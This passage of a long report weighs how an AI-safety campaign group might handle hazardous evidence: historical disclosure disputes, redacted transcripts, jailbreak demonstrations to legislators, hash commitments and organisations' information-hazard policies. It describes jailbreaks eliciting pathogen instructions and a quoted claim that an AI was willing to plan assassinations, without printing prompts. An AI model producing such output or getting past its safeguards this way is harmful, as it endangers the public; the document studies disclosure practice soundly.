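*The Progressive* had proved much of Knoll's point before it printed the article. The government had gone to court over a freelance writer's work, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the draft described the weapon's essential design. The public could learn both facts without reading the draft. But campaigners can't count on an opponent to confirm their findings like this, since an AI company that receives an awkward transcript may not reply.

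### Chemical plants and the right to know

American environmental groups faced a similar choice over accident plans. A 1990 law required plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file these plans by June 1999. Each plan included a worst case, showing how far a toxic cloud might spread and how many people lived in its path, which for some plants was a million or more.

Environmental groups planned to put worst-case scenarios for chemical accidents in an anonymous, searchable online database, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA to Release Data on Worst Case Scenarios*, which quotes an opponent of the idea. The FBI and CIA objected. A 1999 fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, announced the law that limited access that August. Beierle's *The Benefits and Costs of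 Environmental Information Disclosure* (2003) explains that people could then read paper copies in about 50 federal reading rooms and at local planning offices. They had to show identification and could not make copies.

The rest of each plan could still go online, and OMB Watch, a nonprofit that campaigned for open government, had been publishing it on its Right-to-Know Network since 1999. After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA took the plans off its website, but OMB Watch left its copy up and later sued for newer data. OMB Watch's *Right-To-Know Advocates Win Battle for Access to Chemical Security Data* (2005) announced updated information on more than 18,000 plants. The group argued that its summaries were "not blueprints for terrorists" and that residents needed them to demand safer plants.

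The US Public Interest Research Group did the opposite and took down its own 1999 report. One of its campaigners told the Associated Press that the data would not be very useful to terrorists, but *Web Sites Pull Intelligence Data* (Jesdanun, 2001) reports that the group did so to avoid provoking a debate about disclosure at that moment. Its stated reason had more to do with politics than with security. If a campaign group records its reasons for withholding something, members can later tell whether it was protecting the public or its own reputation.

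Until 2004 the EPA required plants to describe the worst case briefly in the summary of their plan, and OMB Watch posted those summaries. They therefore probably revealed some of what Congress had moved to the reading rooms. Volunteers could easily make the same mistake by removing a dangerous answer from a transcript and then paraphrasing it in the introduction.

Beierle found that the restrictions cut out the journalists and campaigners who might have told residents about the risks, and most local planning offices reported no requests for the plans. Some water treatment plants did switch from chlorine gas to a safer chemical, and many observers thought they did so partly to avoid having to file a plan. Beierle could not say whether wider publication would have persuaded more plants to switch.

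Inspectors later found that many of the plants they audited had never filed the required plans, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Inspector General Rips Risk Management Plan Follow-Up*. The society suspects that officials lost interest once the information was secret. Nobody knows whether the secrecy prevented an attack, so the case can't show that either side was right. It does show that a formal right to see information does little good if nobody uses it. A campaign group that shows its evidence only to experts still needs somebody to explain the experts' conclusions to the public.

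### What an open organisation removed

FAS is probably a closer precedent for PauseAI, because it published government information and opposed secrecy on principle. After September 2001 it removed about 200 of its estimated half a million web pages. Wolf (2001) reported in *Secrecy Foe Joins U.S. Move to Scrub Data on Web* that some of these pages showed the locations and layouts of US intelligence buildings, and others described how certain warships operated. Aftergood said that nobody in government had asked FAS to remove the pages and that he expected most of the material to go back online.

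Aftergood knew that a determined person could find such information elsewhere. "Let them work for it," he told Jesdanun. But people could still read deleted FAS pages in Google's cache, according to Search Engine Watch's *Deleted “Sensitive” Information Still Available via Google*. John Pike, a former FAS analyst who had started a rival archive, rejected the whole idea of withholding such information. He compared it to the Soviet Union's refusal to print street maps and phone books, which he thought had destroyed Soviet society.

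Aftergood and Kelly (2002), in *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11*, proposed a general test of three questions for the government. Is the information already public, or easy to deduce? Is there a specific reason to think terrorists could use it, and does it also have good uses? And is there a specific reason the public should know it? They wanted an outside panel to hear appeals, and noted that a similar panel for classified documents had ruled against its own member agencies in 80% of cases.

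They told the government that it had no valid reason to withhold anything already public. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was stricter about what it published itself. Its *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006) explained that FAS did not publish detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons, even though they could be found in the public domain. The two positions are compatible, because a government that withholds a public document loses credibility and may be hiding its own failures, while a private group that declines to reprint one doesn't stop anyone from reading it elsewhere.

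FAS also took down an unclassified report on anti-missile technology after the Department of Homeland Security sent it a warning letter. In The New York Sun's *Watchdog Group Removes Anti-Missile Report From Site*, Aftergood said he had "no interest in the absolute disclosure of absolutely everything". Again, a cached copy was still online that afternoon.

FAS was open about these removals. Readers knew roughly how many pages it had taken down in 2001, what kinds they were and who had made the decision. A campaign group could publish the same kinds of facts each year about the findings it withholds.

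### Redacted transcripts

The easiest way to show that a chatbot has misbehaved is to share a transcript with the dangerous lines blacked out. Slides prepared for a California State Assembly hearing used short extracts from chatbots' answers to questions about making viruses. One extract introduced some laboratory protocols as suitable for research but stopped before the protocols themselves. The slides also included the caveat that models had given some bad and misleading answers.

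From an extract like this, a legislator can see that the model engaged with the question, but not whether the missing text was correct or how many attempts the tester made. A sceptic could also say that the extract shows ordinary help for researchers, and anybody can fake a transcript. A group can answer some of these doubts by giving the date, the number of attempts and refusals, and the model's name, unless naming the model would point attackers to an open weakness. The group should also describe in general terms what each cut removed.

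### Closed demonstrations

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box of a dozen test tubes into a White House briefing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

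The officials could see the tubes, but they had to trust Casagrande about the contents, the recipe and how easily a less experienced person could have followed it. He was better qualified to judge than William Cohen had been with his bag of sugar, but both men relied on a prop that an audience couldn't test. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), a public statement for a Senate forum that December, describes his firm's work more plainly. Working with the developers of leading models, the firm had tried to provoke dangerous answers, designed repeatable tests and run controlled experiments. Controlled experiments are less memorable than a box of test tubes, but they can show whether the chatbot made a difference.

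CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI through live software demos, built an app that got popular models to explain how to make two dangerous pathogens. Its co-founder, Lucas Hansen, showed the app to a reporter, and officials in Washington saw a private demonstration. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* could say only that the output "appeared to be" detailed instructions, because a reporter can watch a model answer without being able to judge the biology. Seeing the answer on a screen may make it more convincing, but not more likely to be correct.

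Another CivAI demonstration was much easier to check. Pluribus News reported that the group cloned the voice and image of California legislator Josh Lowenthal, with his permission. Lowenthal called the results "strikingly accurate", and colleagues who knew him could judge for themselves. An audience can often test claims about dangers like impersonation without expert help. CivAI releases versions of its demonstrations to the public, but it held back at least one that it showed to States Newsroom.

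Some demonstrations let the audience take part. In April 2026 researchers from a counterterrorism centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security invited members of Congress to use models without safeguards at a closed briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Lawmakers could compare these models with ordinary ones that refused dangerous requests. AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers concealed the models' names. This avoided advertising particular models but made the test harder for a lawmaker's staff to repeat.

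Letting people ask their own questions makes it harder for presenters to show only their best examples. The team returned in September with six researchers and eight students to show the models to the rest of Congress. One researcher told the University of Nebraska at Omaha (2026) that lawmakers were surprised that such models existed and were so easy to obtain. A layperson can properly learn both facts from a demonstration, but the lawmakers would have needed a specialist there to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

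A small group could use the same format without producing hazardous output. It might show a legislator that a safeguard fails, let them choose from several harmless requests that the model normally refuses, and leave the weapons questions to an expert.

### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can sometimes replace a dangerous object with a safe one that behaves in much the same way. Microsoft's Paraphrase project had shown on computers that AI could disguise toxins from DNA screening software, but nobody knew whether the disguised versions would work, and making them to find out would have been dangerous.

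*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on harmless proteins instead. The team, which included scientists from Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used AI to rewrite the proteins and checked in the laboratory whether they still worked. The rewritten proteins could have much the same predicted shape as the originals without doing the same job. The team concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept working and escaped detection.

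Other laboratories can repeat this experiment, because the team offered its test proteins as a benchmark. That gives outsiders far more to check than a redacted transcript does. Testing with stand-ins also made the danger look less immediate. A campaign group should be prepared to report such a result about one of its own claims. The method's weakness is that a real toxin might behave differently from the harmless proteins. The experiment was also slow and needed considerable skill and money.

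Stand-ins are easier to set up for chatbots. A volunteer who wants to show that a jailbreak works could tell the chatbot never to reveal an invented password, then use the jailbreak to extract it. Anybody can check whether the password matches. But developers often put extra filters on weapons questions, so a jailbreak that extracts a password may not extract anything about pathogens. A more serious problem is that if the jailbreak does work on both, publishing the prompt is dangerous even though the password is harmless. The volunteer can safely publish the result, but should show the prompt only to the developer or a trusted checker.

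### Confirmation by a named expert

A group can also ask an expert to examine the evidence and say publicly what they found. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, most people could not test the company's claims about the model's hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones. People who could not use the model could still see who had tested it and consider the institute's record.

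The institute also said it couldn't tell from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported in the trade press. Readers benefit from knowing this limit, but campaigners may be tempted to leave it out. "A government institute has confirmed the danger" is a much broader claim than "a government institute found that the model could attack a weakly defended test network".

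The reliability of a confirmation depends on the expert's access and independence. A biologist who sees one page of a transcript can't judge the whole, and a computer scientist may not be able to judge the biology. A campaign group could ask its expert to sign a short public statement of what they saw, what they tested, what they could not check and whether anyone paid them. The group should agree beforehand to publish the statement even if the expert disagrees with it, so that it can't keep asking experts until it finds one who shares its alarm.

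### Publishing a hash

A group may want to prove later that it had a finding on a certain date, without showing the finding now. It can do this with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 64 characters. Here are the first eight for two nearly identical texts:

| Text | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba |
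| Hello | 185f8db3 |

Capitalizing a single letter in the file changes its hash completely. The method is also designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, or reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

Suppose a volunteer finds a jailbreak on 1 March. They save the transcript, add a long random string to the file and post the file's hash publicly. In June the developer denies that the chatbot ever gave such an answer. The volunteer then shows the file to a reviewer whom both sides trust, and the reviewer calculates its hash. If it matches the posted one, the volunteer had exactly that file by 1 March.

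The random string stops readers from guessing what the file contains. If a file contained only the name of one of ten chatbots, a reader could calculate the hashes of all ten names and see which one matched. With a long random string in the file, the reader would have to guess the string too, so the volunteer must keep it private until the check.

A matching hash doesn't show that the chatbot wrote the answer or that the answer was correct, because a volunteer could hash an invented transcript just as easily as a real one. A dishonest group could also post fifty hashes of contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Groups should therefore describe in public what each hash covers, and post it somewhere that establishes the date and doesn't let them quietly edit it.

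Someone also has to keep the file unchanged, because even saving it in a different format may change the hash. Keeping it conflicts with the advice to delete dangerous transcripts quickly, and a British volunteer who does so may be taking a legal risk. The group could leave the file with an expert who has a lawful reason to hold it and keep only the hash. It could also hash the prompt and the answer separately, each with its own random string, so that the expert could later show a reviewer one without the other.

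### Does withheld evidence invite exaggeration?

People who withhold their evidence can exaggerate with little fear of correction. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that AI might supply all the missing pieces for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He admitted that the models of the time could fill in only some of the steps, and unreliably. According to Fox News, he also said that his company had briefed government officials on its assessment and that all of them had found the results "disquieting".

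The public learned how the officials felt without learning what they had seen. The later RAND studies and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues have neither confirmed nor refuted Amodei's forecast. It may have been reasonable, but outsiders in 2023 had little basis for judging it.

Claude Mythos Preview caused a similar argument. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. Wiblin asked the same question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. He had presented an explainer about the model for 80,000 Hours a few days after the announcement, and later put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at about 50%.

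In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims about the model with the public evidence. Anthropic had said that Mythos was much better at both finding and exploiting software flaws. The reviewers combined about 15 benchmarks for exploitation and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at scores from an earlier, weaker version.

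The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The reviewers concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

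So part of the claim held up well and part remained uncertain. Although few people could use the model, outsiders could check the claim because Anthropic had been specific and had let other organisations test the model. Those organisations reported their results, including disappointing ones, and public databases recorded the flaws. If a campaign group says only "we have seen something terrifying", outsiders have nothing to check. The group would do better to say which model it tested, what the model did, how often and compared with what, and to invite someone else to repeat the test.

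### A flyer and its sources

A group can often avoid the problem by relying on evidence that others have published. A flyer page by PauseAI Pittsburgh lists alarming things AI systems have done, with sources. One entry reads "Created 40k chemical weapon candidates in six hours" and cites *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a scientific paper. The flyer names the capability but not the molecules or the method. A sceptical reader can look up the paper and learn that the AI only predicted that the molecules would be toxic.

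Citing a paper points readers to any detail it contains, so the volunteer who chooses the sources should read them first. The flyer probably adds very little risk when the paper is as well known as this one.

The flyer's worse problem is that some headlines overstate their sources. "Hired a hitman on the dark web" rests on a quotation from Elder Plinius, who is known for jailbreaking chatbots. In it, he said that an AI had shown "willingness and ability" to plan assassinations and negotiate with hitmen, but not that it had hired anyone. By contrast, the word "simulated" in "Launched simulated nukes" makes clear that no real weapon was involved. Anyone can catch the hitman error by reading the quotation printed below the headline. If the evidence had been a private transcript, only the group could have caught it.

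## What information hazard policies exist, and would they work in a volunteer group?

A group that keeps a transcript private must decide who may read it, who can release it and how anyone can challenge those decisions. Several AI safety organisations have made rules about this for their own work. Volunteer groups face much the same practical problems, although most of these organisations employ researchers and worry mainly about ideas that would speed up AI development, while volunteers are more likely to come across a jailbreak.

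### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) to stop the spread of discoveries that could make AI more capable. It expected some of its staff to make such discoveries while studying how to make AI safe. The policy applies only to information that could advance AI capabilities, such as code that trains models faster, and not to facts that would merely embarrass Conjecture. It also bars staff from revealing that the company uses, or is interested in, a published technique of this kind, because that would draw attention to the technique.

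Staff treat each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while members of certain groups may know about a private one. Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about the project and which facts they may discuss more freely. People on a secret project can tell colleagues that they are working on something secret, but nothing more. If anyone asks directly, staff should admit that they have a policy of withholding some things and explain why.

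A coordinator, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. The coordinator and the project's leader choose the level for each new project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. Any member of a secret project can propose letting another person in, but must discuss it with the project's leader and then give all the existing members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto even a unanimous choice.

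Releasing information is much harder. All members of a secret project and the coordinator must agree before it becomes private. Making a private project public requires agreement from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. These rules protect against one overconfident person, but they also give every member a veto. One reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, and suggested a rule that depends less on group size.

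Conjecture enforces the policy with non-disclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who deliberately breaks it, including senior leaders. If the coordinator is suspected, the next person in the line of succession judges the case. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first months, so that staff would report them quickly. The whole company discusses the policy every quarter, and project leaders check that their access lists are up to date.

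The original version listed the line of succession as four first names. The version on the company's site uses job titles, which is better for an organisation whose people change often. But a later clause on the same page still lists the four names, so a group that copies the idea should check that its rules are consistent about who is in charge.

The company restricted access because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%, compared with about 86% for three people. For 30 people, the chance falls to 4% if each person's is 90%, and is still only 74% if each person's is 99%. These percentages are illustrative and assume that people leak independently.

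It is harder to say how well the policy worked. One reader asked for an update after six months so that other organisations could learn from it, but noted that Conjecture might find it hard to give one without leaking something. Another worried that a person with great power over a project but no regular contact with it would slow everything down. This reader imagined a project finishing two months late because its members could not reach a busy coordinator to ask whether they could consult three helpful colleagues. The proposed remedy was to make the coordinator responsible for answering extremely quickly whenever a team was waiting.

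Another suggestion, which would suit campaigners especially well, is for an organisation to agree in advance on statements about what it knows, check them for accidental clues and have its members rehearse them. A spokesperson could then give a journalist a better answer than "I can't talk about that".

### MIRI's default of silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, adopted a broader and simpler rule. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

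One reason was that MIRI couldn't predict where a theoretical insight would lead. Some insights are like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Others are like probability theory, which isn't needed to recognise a picture of a cat but was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's work was of the second kind, publishing it could help developers build dangerous systems sooner. MIRI therefore accepted that it might not release its work for a very long time.

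MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing for outsiders took time, and MIRI thought its half-finished ideas were of little use to them. Its researchers also noticed that they shied away from promising ideas they hadn't yet checked for hazards. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new rule let them share an idea with colleagues and assess the risk only before wider release.

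MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and considered these drawbacks substantial. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project its executive director, Nate Soares, had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Because the work was private, outsiders could do little to help him find out. Money was less of a problem, since MIRI received about $6.4 million that year, mostly from Open Philanthropy, but PauseAI could not count on a donor that generous.

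In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), MIRI researcher Abram Demski wrote that highly secret work had left him somewhat burned out, and that he never knew exactly what was supposed to happen if the researchers came up with a good enough result. He also thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He still believed that some dangerous work should be secret. This is one person's account, written after MIRI had closed his team, but the problems he describes match those MIRI had predicted.

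MIRI could work under this policy partly because it had stopped trying to persuade people. In 2018 it explained that it aimed to make progress on research and was leaving outreach to others. MIRI has since made policy and communications its main focus. A campaign group has that focus from the start, so the same default would prevent it from doing most of its job.

### Anthropic's case-by-case review

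Anthropic, which builds frontier models and studies their safety, explained in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also tries to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research first, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

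A reader asked whether this left too much safety research open. Engineers at Stanford had recently designed a more efficient kind of model and said it was inspired by studies of how existing models work internally, some of them Anthropic's. An Anthropic employee answered that the company doesn't assume any area of research is safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe.

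Case-by-case review can deal with unforeseen findings, but it depends heavily on the reviewers. Outsiders who don't know the criteria can't tell whether a company is withholding something because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable. Another reader suggested that Anthropic show such policies to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on them. Anthropic now does something similar with its model risk reports. It publishes them with some redactions, for example about training methods, and aims to have independent experts review them.

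Daniel Tan, who writes about AI alignment, speculated in May 2026 that AI companies probably have safety findings they can never publish, because they are too closely tied to secrets about how the companies train their models. If he is right, Anthropic's kind of review keeps some safety findings from the public, and nobody outside can measure how much is lost. A campaign group doesn't have training secrets to protect, so it could publish its criteria and keep only the hazardous detail private.

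### An open event with a closed door

The closest match to a volunteer group is a biosecurity hackathon, a short competition open to outside teams, that Apart Research, BlueDot Impact and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub organised for 24 to 26 April 2026. The organisers expected more than 100 teams, some online and some at local sites, to work on subjects such as DNA screening and early outbreak detection for prizes totalling $6,000 (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, 2026).

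The organisers planned to review every submission for information hazards before publishing it, restrict code and data that would make misuse easier, and have participants attend a session on responsible disclosure. They had also ruled out some tracks that would have directly tested the limits of biosafety measures. Ruling out tracks is probably the most useful of these measures for volunteers, because a group doesn't have to protect findings its members never produced. PauseAI could do the same by not inviting volunteers to compare how well chatbots give weapons advice.

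Under this plan, the organisers controlled what they published, but participants worked on their own computers and could have posted their work themselves. An open chat server would have the same weakness. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues wrote before the event, so they don't report whether anyone posted their work or how many submissions the reviewers held back. The same team ran a hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026, which drew over 500 participants and 70 projects. It showed that an open event can attract many people and still have a few reviewers check the finished work, but it was on a different subject.

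The four policies answer the same questions very differently:

| | Conjecture | MIRI | Anthropic | Hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information that advances AI capabilities | Most of its research | All research releases | Teams' submissions |
| Who decides | Coordinator and project leader, but every member must approve a release | The institute, by an explicit decision | The company, with formal review of hard cases | The organisers |
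| How fast | Secrecy at once, release with no deadline | Possibly after very long delays | No stated deadline | Before publication |
| Who may know | People on a list, or members of named groups | Staff, and sometimes trusted outsiders | Unspecified in its public account | The team and the reviewers |
| How a decision is reviewed | Members can propose a new level, and the policy has a quarterly review | Staff may reconsider later | No stated appeal | No stated appeal |

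### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

Researchers could agree on a common set of rules instead of each organisation writing its own. In September 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work MIRI counted among its most interesting public research of that year, called for people who work on AI alignment to debate information hazards in public and arrive at concrete guidelines. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020), a blog post about the proposal, quotes the basic argument that if AI is dangerous, research into AI might be dangerous too.

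One person replied that guidelines imposed from outside make researchers defensive, so the wider AI research community should help write them. Kosoy answered that the guidelines were only for alignment researchers. Most AI researchers, Kosoy said, didn't share their view of the risks and were the people Kosoy wanted to withhold information from. The critic still thought it unwise for a small community to decide what to keep from everyone else without consulting the people affected.

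This disagreement would be more awkward for a campaign group. The group may not want an AI company to see an idea for faster training, but it needs the same company to see a jailbreak. A shared policy would therefore have to name different recipients for different hazards, rather than rule out telling developers in general.

Another reply proposed a less ambitious option, a page of useful reading and the names of trusted people who had offered to give advice in confidence. A similar proposal in biosecurity was a hotline that newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something was hazardous. A volunteer group could set up either much more easily than a full policy. But someone has to answer the messages, and a frightened newcomer may put the dangerous detail in the first one, so the group should ask for only a general description.

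### Stop publishing, or have no rule at all

Leake (2024) would go much further than Conjecture. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* argues that nearly all such work is potentially hazardous. Leake reasons that safety researchers must succeed before others build an uncontrollable system, and that far more people are working on making AI powerful than on making it safe, so even an idea that helps both groups could do more harm than good. Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing more attention to it can still make things worse. Calling an idea frightening doesn't help either, in Leake's view, because it still shows people which ideas are powerful.

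Leake admitted that researchers had no good system for sharing work privately and advised them to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. Leake's post makes an exception for writing that improves people's judgement or persuades developers that their work is dangerous. Much of PauseAI's material would probably qualify, so even this very strict position doesn't require campaigners to be silent.

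Critics replied that researchers think badly when they are afraid to speak, and that ideas that greatly advance AI are hard to come up with. They also argued that most ideas are worth little until somebody has tested them, so an untested suggestion on a forum is unlikely to change much. One critic offered a rough calculation. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only about 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this halved the pace of safety research, the loss would be much greater.

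The calculation holds only if safety researchers' ideas are no more useful to developers than anyone else's. Leake's side had a good counterexample in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. The critic doubted that this one method had made so much difference. Leake later described the post as partly an attempt to make people think before they publish, an aim that is much easier to accept than the claim in its title.

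At the other extreme, an open group could have no special rule for hazardous information and rely on its ordinary code of conduct and its members' common sense, much as PauseAI does now. This has advantages for a group with few staff. Nobody gains the power to hide things, newcomers have nothing extra to learn, and moderators can still delete a post that alarms them.

One argument for openness is that knowledge that everybody has can't be extremely dangerous, because society can regulate some other step that an attacker needs. For example, a government can control laboratory materials even if a method is public. This is true only if somebody has already secured that step. For a jailbreak of a downloaded model, the other step may be no more than getting a fairly powerful computer. Having no rule also leaves the decision to whichever volunteer is most eager to post.

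### What changes when members are volunteers

Unlike Conjecture, MIRI and Anthropic, which choose their staff, an open group lets in almost anyone. Conjecture counts public Discord channels as public, so by its standards everything in PauseAI's open channels has already been published. A "private" level would be little better in a group whose members come and go freely, because nobody could say who was in the group. Conjecture advises its staff to use that level sparingly. Sharing information only with three or four people named on a written list could still work.

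When a group has turnover, more people know a secret than its current member list shows. Suppose a panel of three replaces one member every six months and briefs each newcomer on all old cases. After three years, nine people will have read the oldest findings. If each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all nine do is about 63%. The panel can avoid this by showing newcomers only new cases. It should also copy Conjecture's practice of recording former members separately, since they still know what they read.

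A group can't fire a volunteer who breaks its policy, and someone banned from its server still knows any prompts they have seen. It could ask reviewers to sign a confidentiality agreement, but it would need money and a willing lawyer to enforce one. Conjecture expected its policy to rely mostly on reputation, which works among alignment researchers because the field is small. Someone using a nickname on Discord has much less to lose. The group should therefore choose reviewers whose real names it knows and who have a professional reputation or a long record with the movement.

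Reviewers also need expertise. Anthropic can ask its own specialists about an unfamiliar finding, and the hackathon had more than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations. A local chapter may have nobody who can tell whether a protein sequence matters. Its moderators could enforce a short list of banned content themselves, but they should find an outside expert for doubtful cases before an urgent one comes up.

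Dangerous details are also hard to keep out of a volunteer group's chat logs. Conjecture tells staff to share secret information by speaking rather than writing where possible, but a volunteer's finding is usually already text, and the easiest way to ask about it is to paste it into the chat. Other members, bots and websites may copy the message before a moderator sees it. A review at publication, like the hackathon's, would come too late. Volunteers need to know in advance to report only the claim, then wait for someone to tell them where to send the details.

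Speed matters even more in a volunteer group than in a company, because a paid researcher will usually wait for a coordinator, but a volunteer can post the finding elsewhere and leave. Volunteer reviewers also have jobs and holidays that can delay their replies. As an invented example, suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of being able to answer within a day. A single gatekeeper would meet that deadline 80% of the time, and two particular people who both had to answer would meet it 64% of the time. If any two from a rota of four were enough, the figure would rise to about 97%. This assumes that the reviewers' absences are unrelated, which wouldn't hold if they all went to the same conference. Only two of the four need to read each finding if the volunteer sends the detail only to the two who reply.

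### Five options

Given these facts, a group could not copy any of the four policies whole, but it could borrow parts of each. The table below compares five approaches. Some can be combined, and a review panel would need a content rule so that volunteers know what to send it. The one-gatekeeper option assumes a volunteer coordinator with powers like those of Conjecture's coordinator, and the reviewers in the last column come from a rota.

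| | No rule | General secrecy | Narrow content rule | One gatekeeper | Two reviewers with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nothing specific | All technical findings | A short list, such as working jailbreaks and weapons instructions | Whatever members report or the gatekeeper notices | Listed content and doubtful cases |
| Who decides | Whoever has the finding | Leaders | The author, then a moderator | One named person | Two people, who ask an expert when unsure |
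| How fast | At once | Slow, with no pressure to release | At once for clear cases | Fast if the person is available | About a day with a good rota, longer if they need an expert |
| Who may know | Anyone | A small inner circle | The finder, and whoever can fix the problem | The finder and the gatekeeper | The finder, two reviewers and sometimes an expert |
| How a decision is reviewed | Members argue afterwards, when copies may exist | Leaders review themselves | Members can debate the list in public | A deputy or the board can hear an appeal | A different reviewer or expert can reconsider it |
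| Main strength | Costs nothing and gives nobody extra power | Fewest accidental disclosures, if members obey | Newcomers can learn it in minutes | Simple, with very few people exposed | Catches more mistakes than one person would |
| Main weakness | The most reckless member decides for everyone | Loses recruits, criticism and most of the campaign | Misses dangers that nobody listed | One person's absence or bad judgement affects every case | Needs reliable volunteers and willing experts |

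## How would the rival policies handle five ordinary cases?

An open group may already have a confidential procedure for other sensitive reports, as PauseAI does for harassment and other harm to people. A group could adapt much of PauseAI's procedure for hazardous technical detail, whether it chose a narrow content rule, a single gatekeeper or two reviewers.

### PauseAI's safeguarding procedure as a model

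Under PauseAI's safeguarding protocol, anyone worried about a person's safety reports the concern to the Designated Safeguarding Contact, who has a deputy. The person reporting doesn't need to be certain and shouldn't investigate. The contact acknowledges the report, checks for immediate danger and tells only the people who need to know. While assessing the report, the contact may restrict someone's access to a channel as a precaution, which isn't a finding of fault. Records go into a restricted inbox or folder, never the general Notion workspace, and chapter leaders delete their own notes after sending them in.

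Most of this advice would also apply to jailbreaks. A volunteer with a jailbreak also needs a named person to contact and a backup for when that person is away. A moderator could hide a post as a precaution without accusing its author of anything. The advice not to investigate matters even more here, because a moderator who tests a working prompt produces a second dangerous answer.

Record-keeping would have to change. PauseAI asks people to write down what happened, in the person's own words where possible, but a word-for-word record of a jailbreak would reproduce the jailbreak, so a first report should give only the model, the subject and the date. The group would also need a different contact, since someone who handles harassment well may know nothing about pathogens. Safeguarding cases normally stay private, whereas campaigners will often want to publish the claim that a danger exists.

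Complaints about the contact or senior leaders should go to someone else. The protocol and PauseAI's code of conduct both require an independent route for them, but both list the outside person as "to be confirmed". A group should name that person before it starts withholding information, because leaders could otherwise use the policy to hide their own mistakes.

### What deleting a Discord message achieves

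Deleting a message stops members who haven't seen it from reading it on the server. Discord warns that cached uploads, which could include a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, may take some time to clear. The company keeps backups for 30 to 45 days and may keep public posts for 180 days to two years, for example to train software that detects rule-breaking. If a frightened newcomer deletes their account, Discord still displays the post, but without their name.

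Copies outside the company are a bigger problem. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 2.05 billion messages from 3,167 public servers, about a tenth of those in Discord's public directory. The researchers gathered it in just over two weeks, using tools that Discord provides for software developers. They replaced usernames with pseudonyms, which protects the people who posted, but they kept the text, including any dangerous instructions. If a moderator deleted a message from Discord a month later, the copy would remain.

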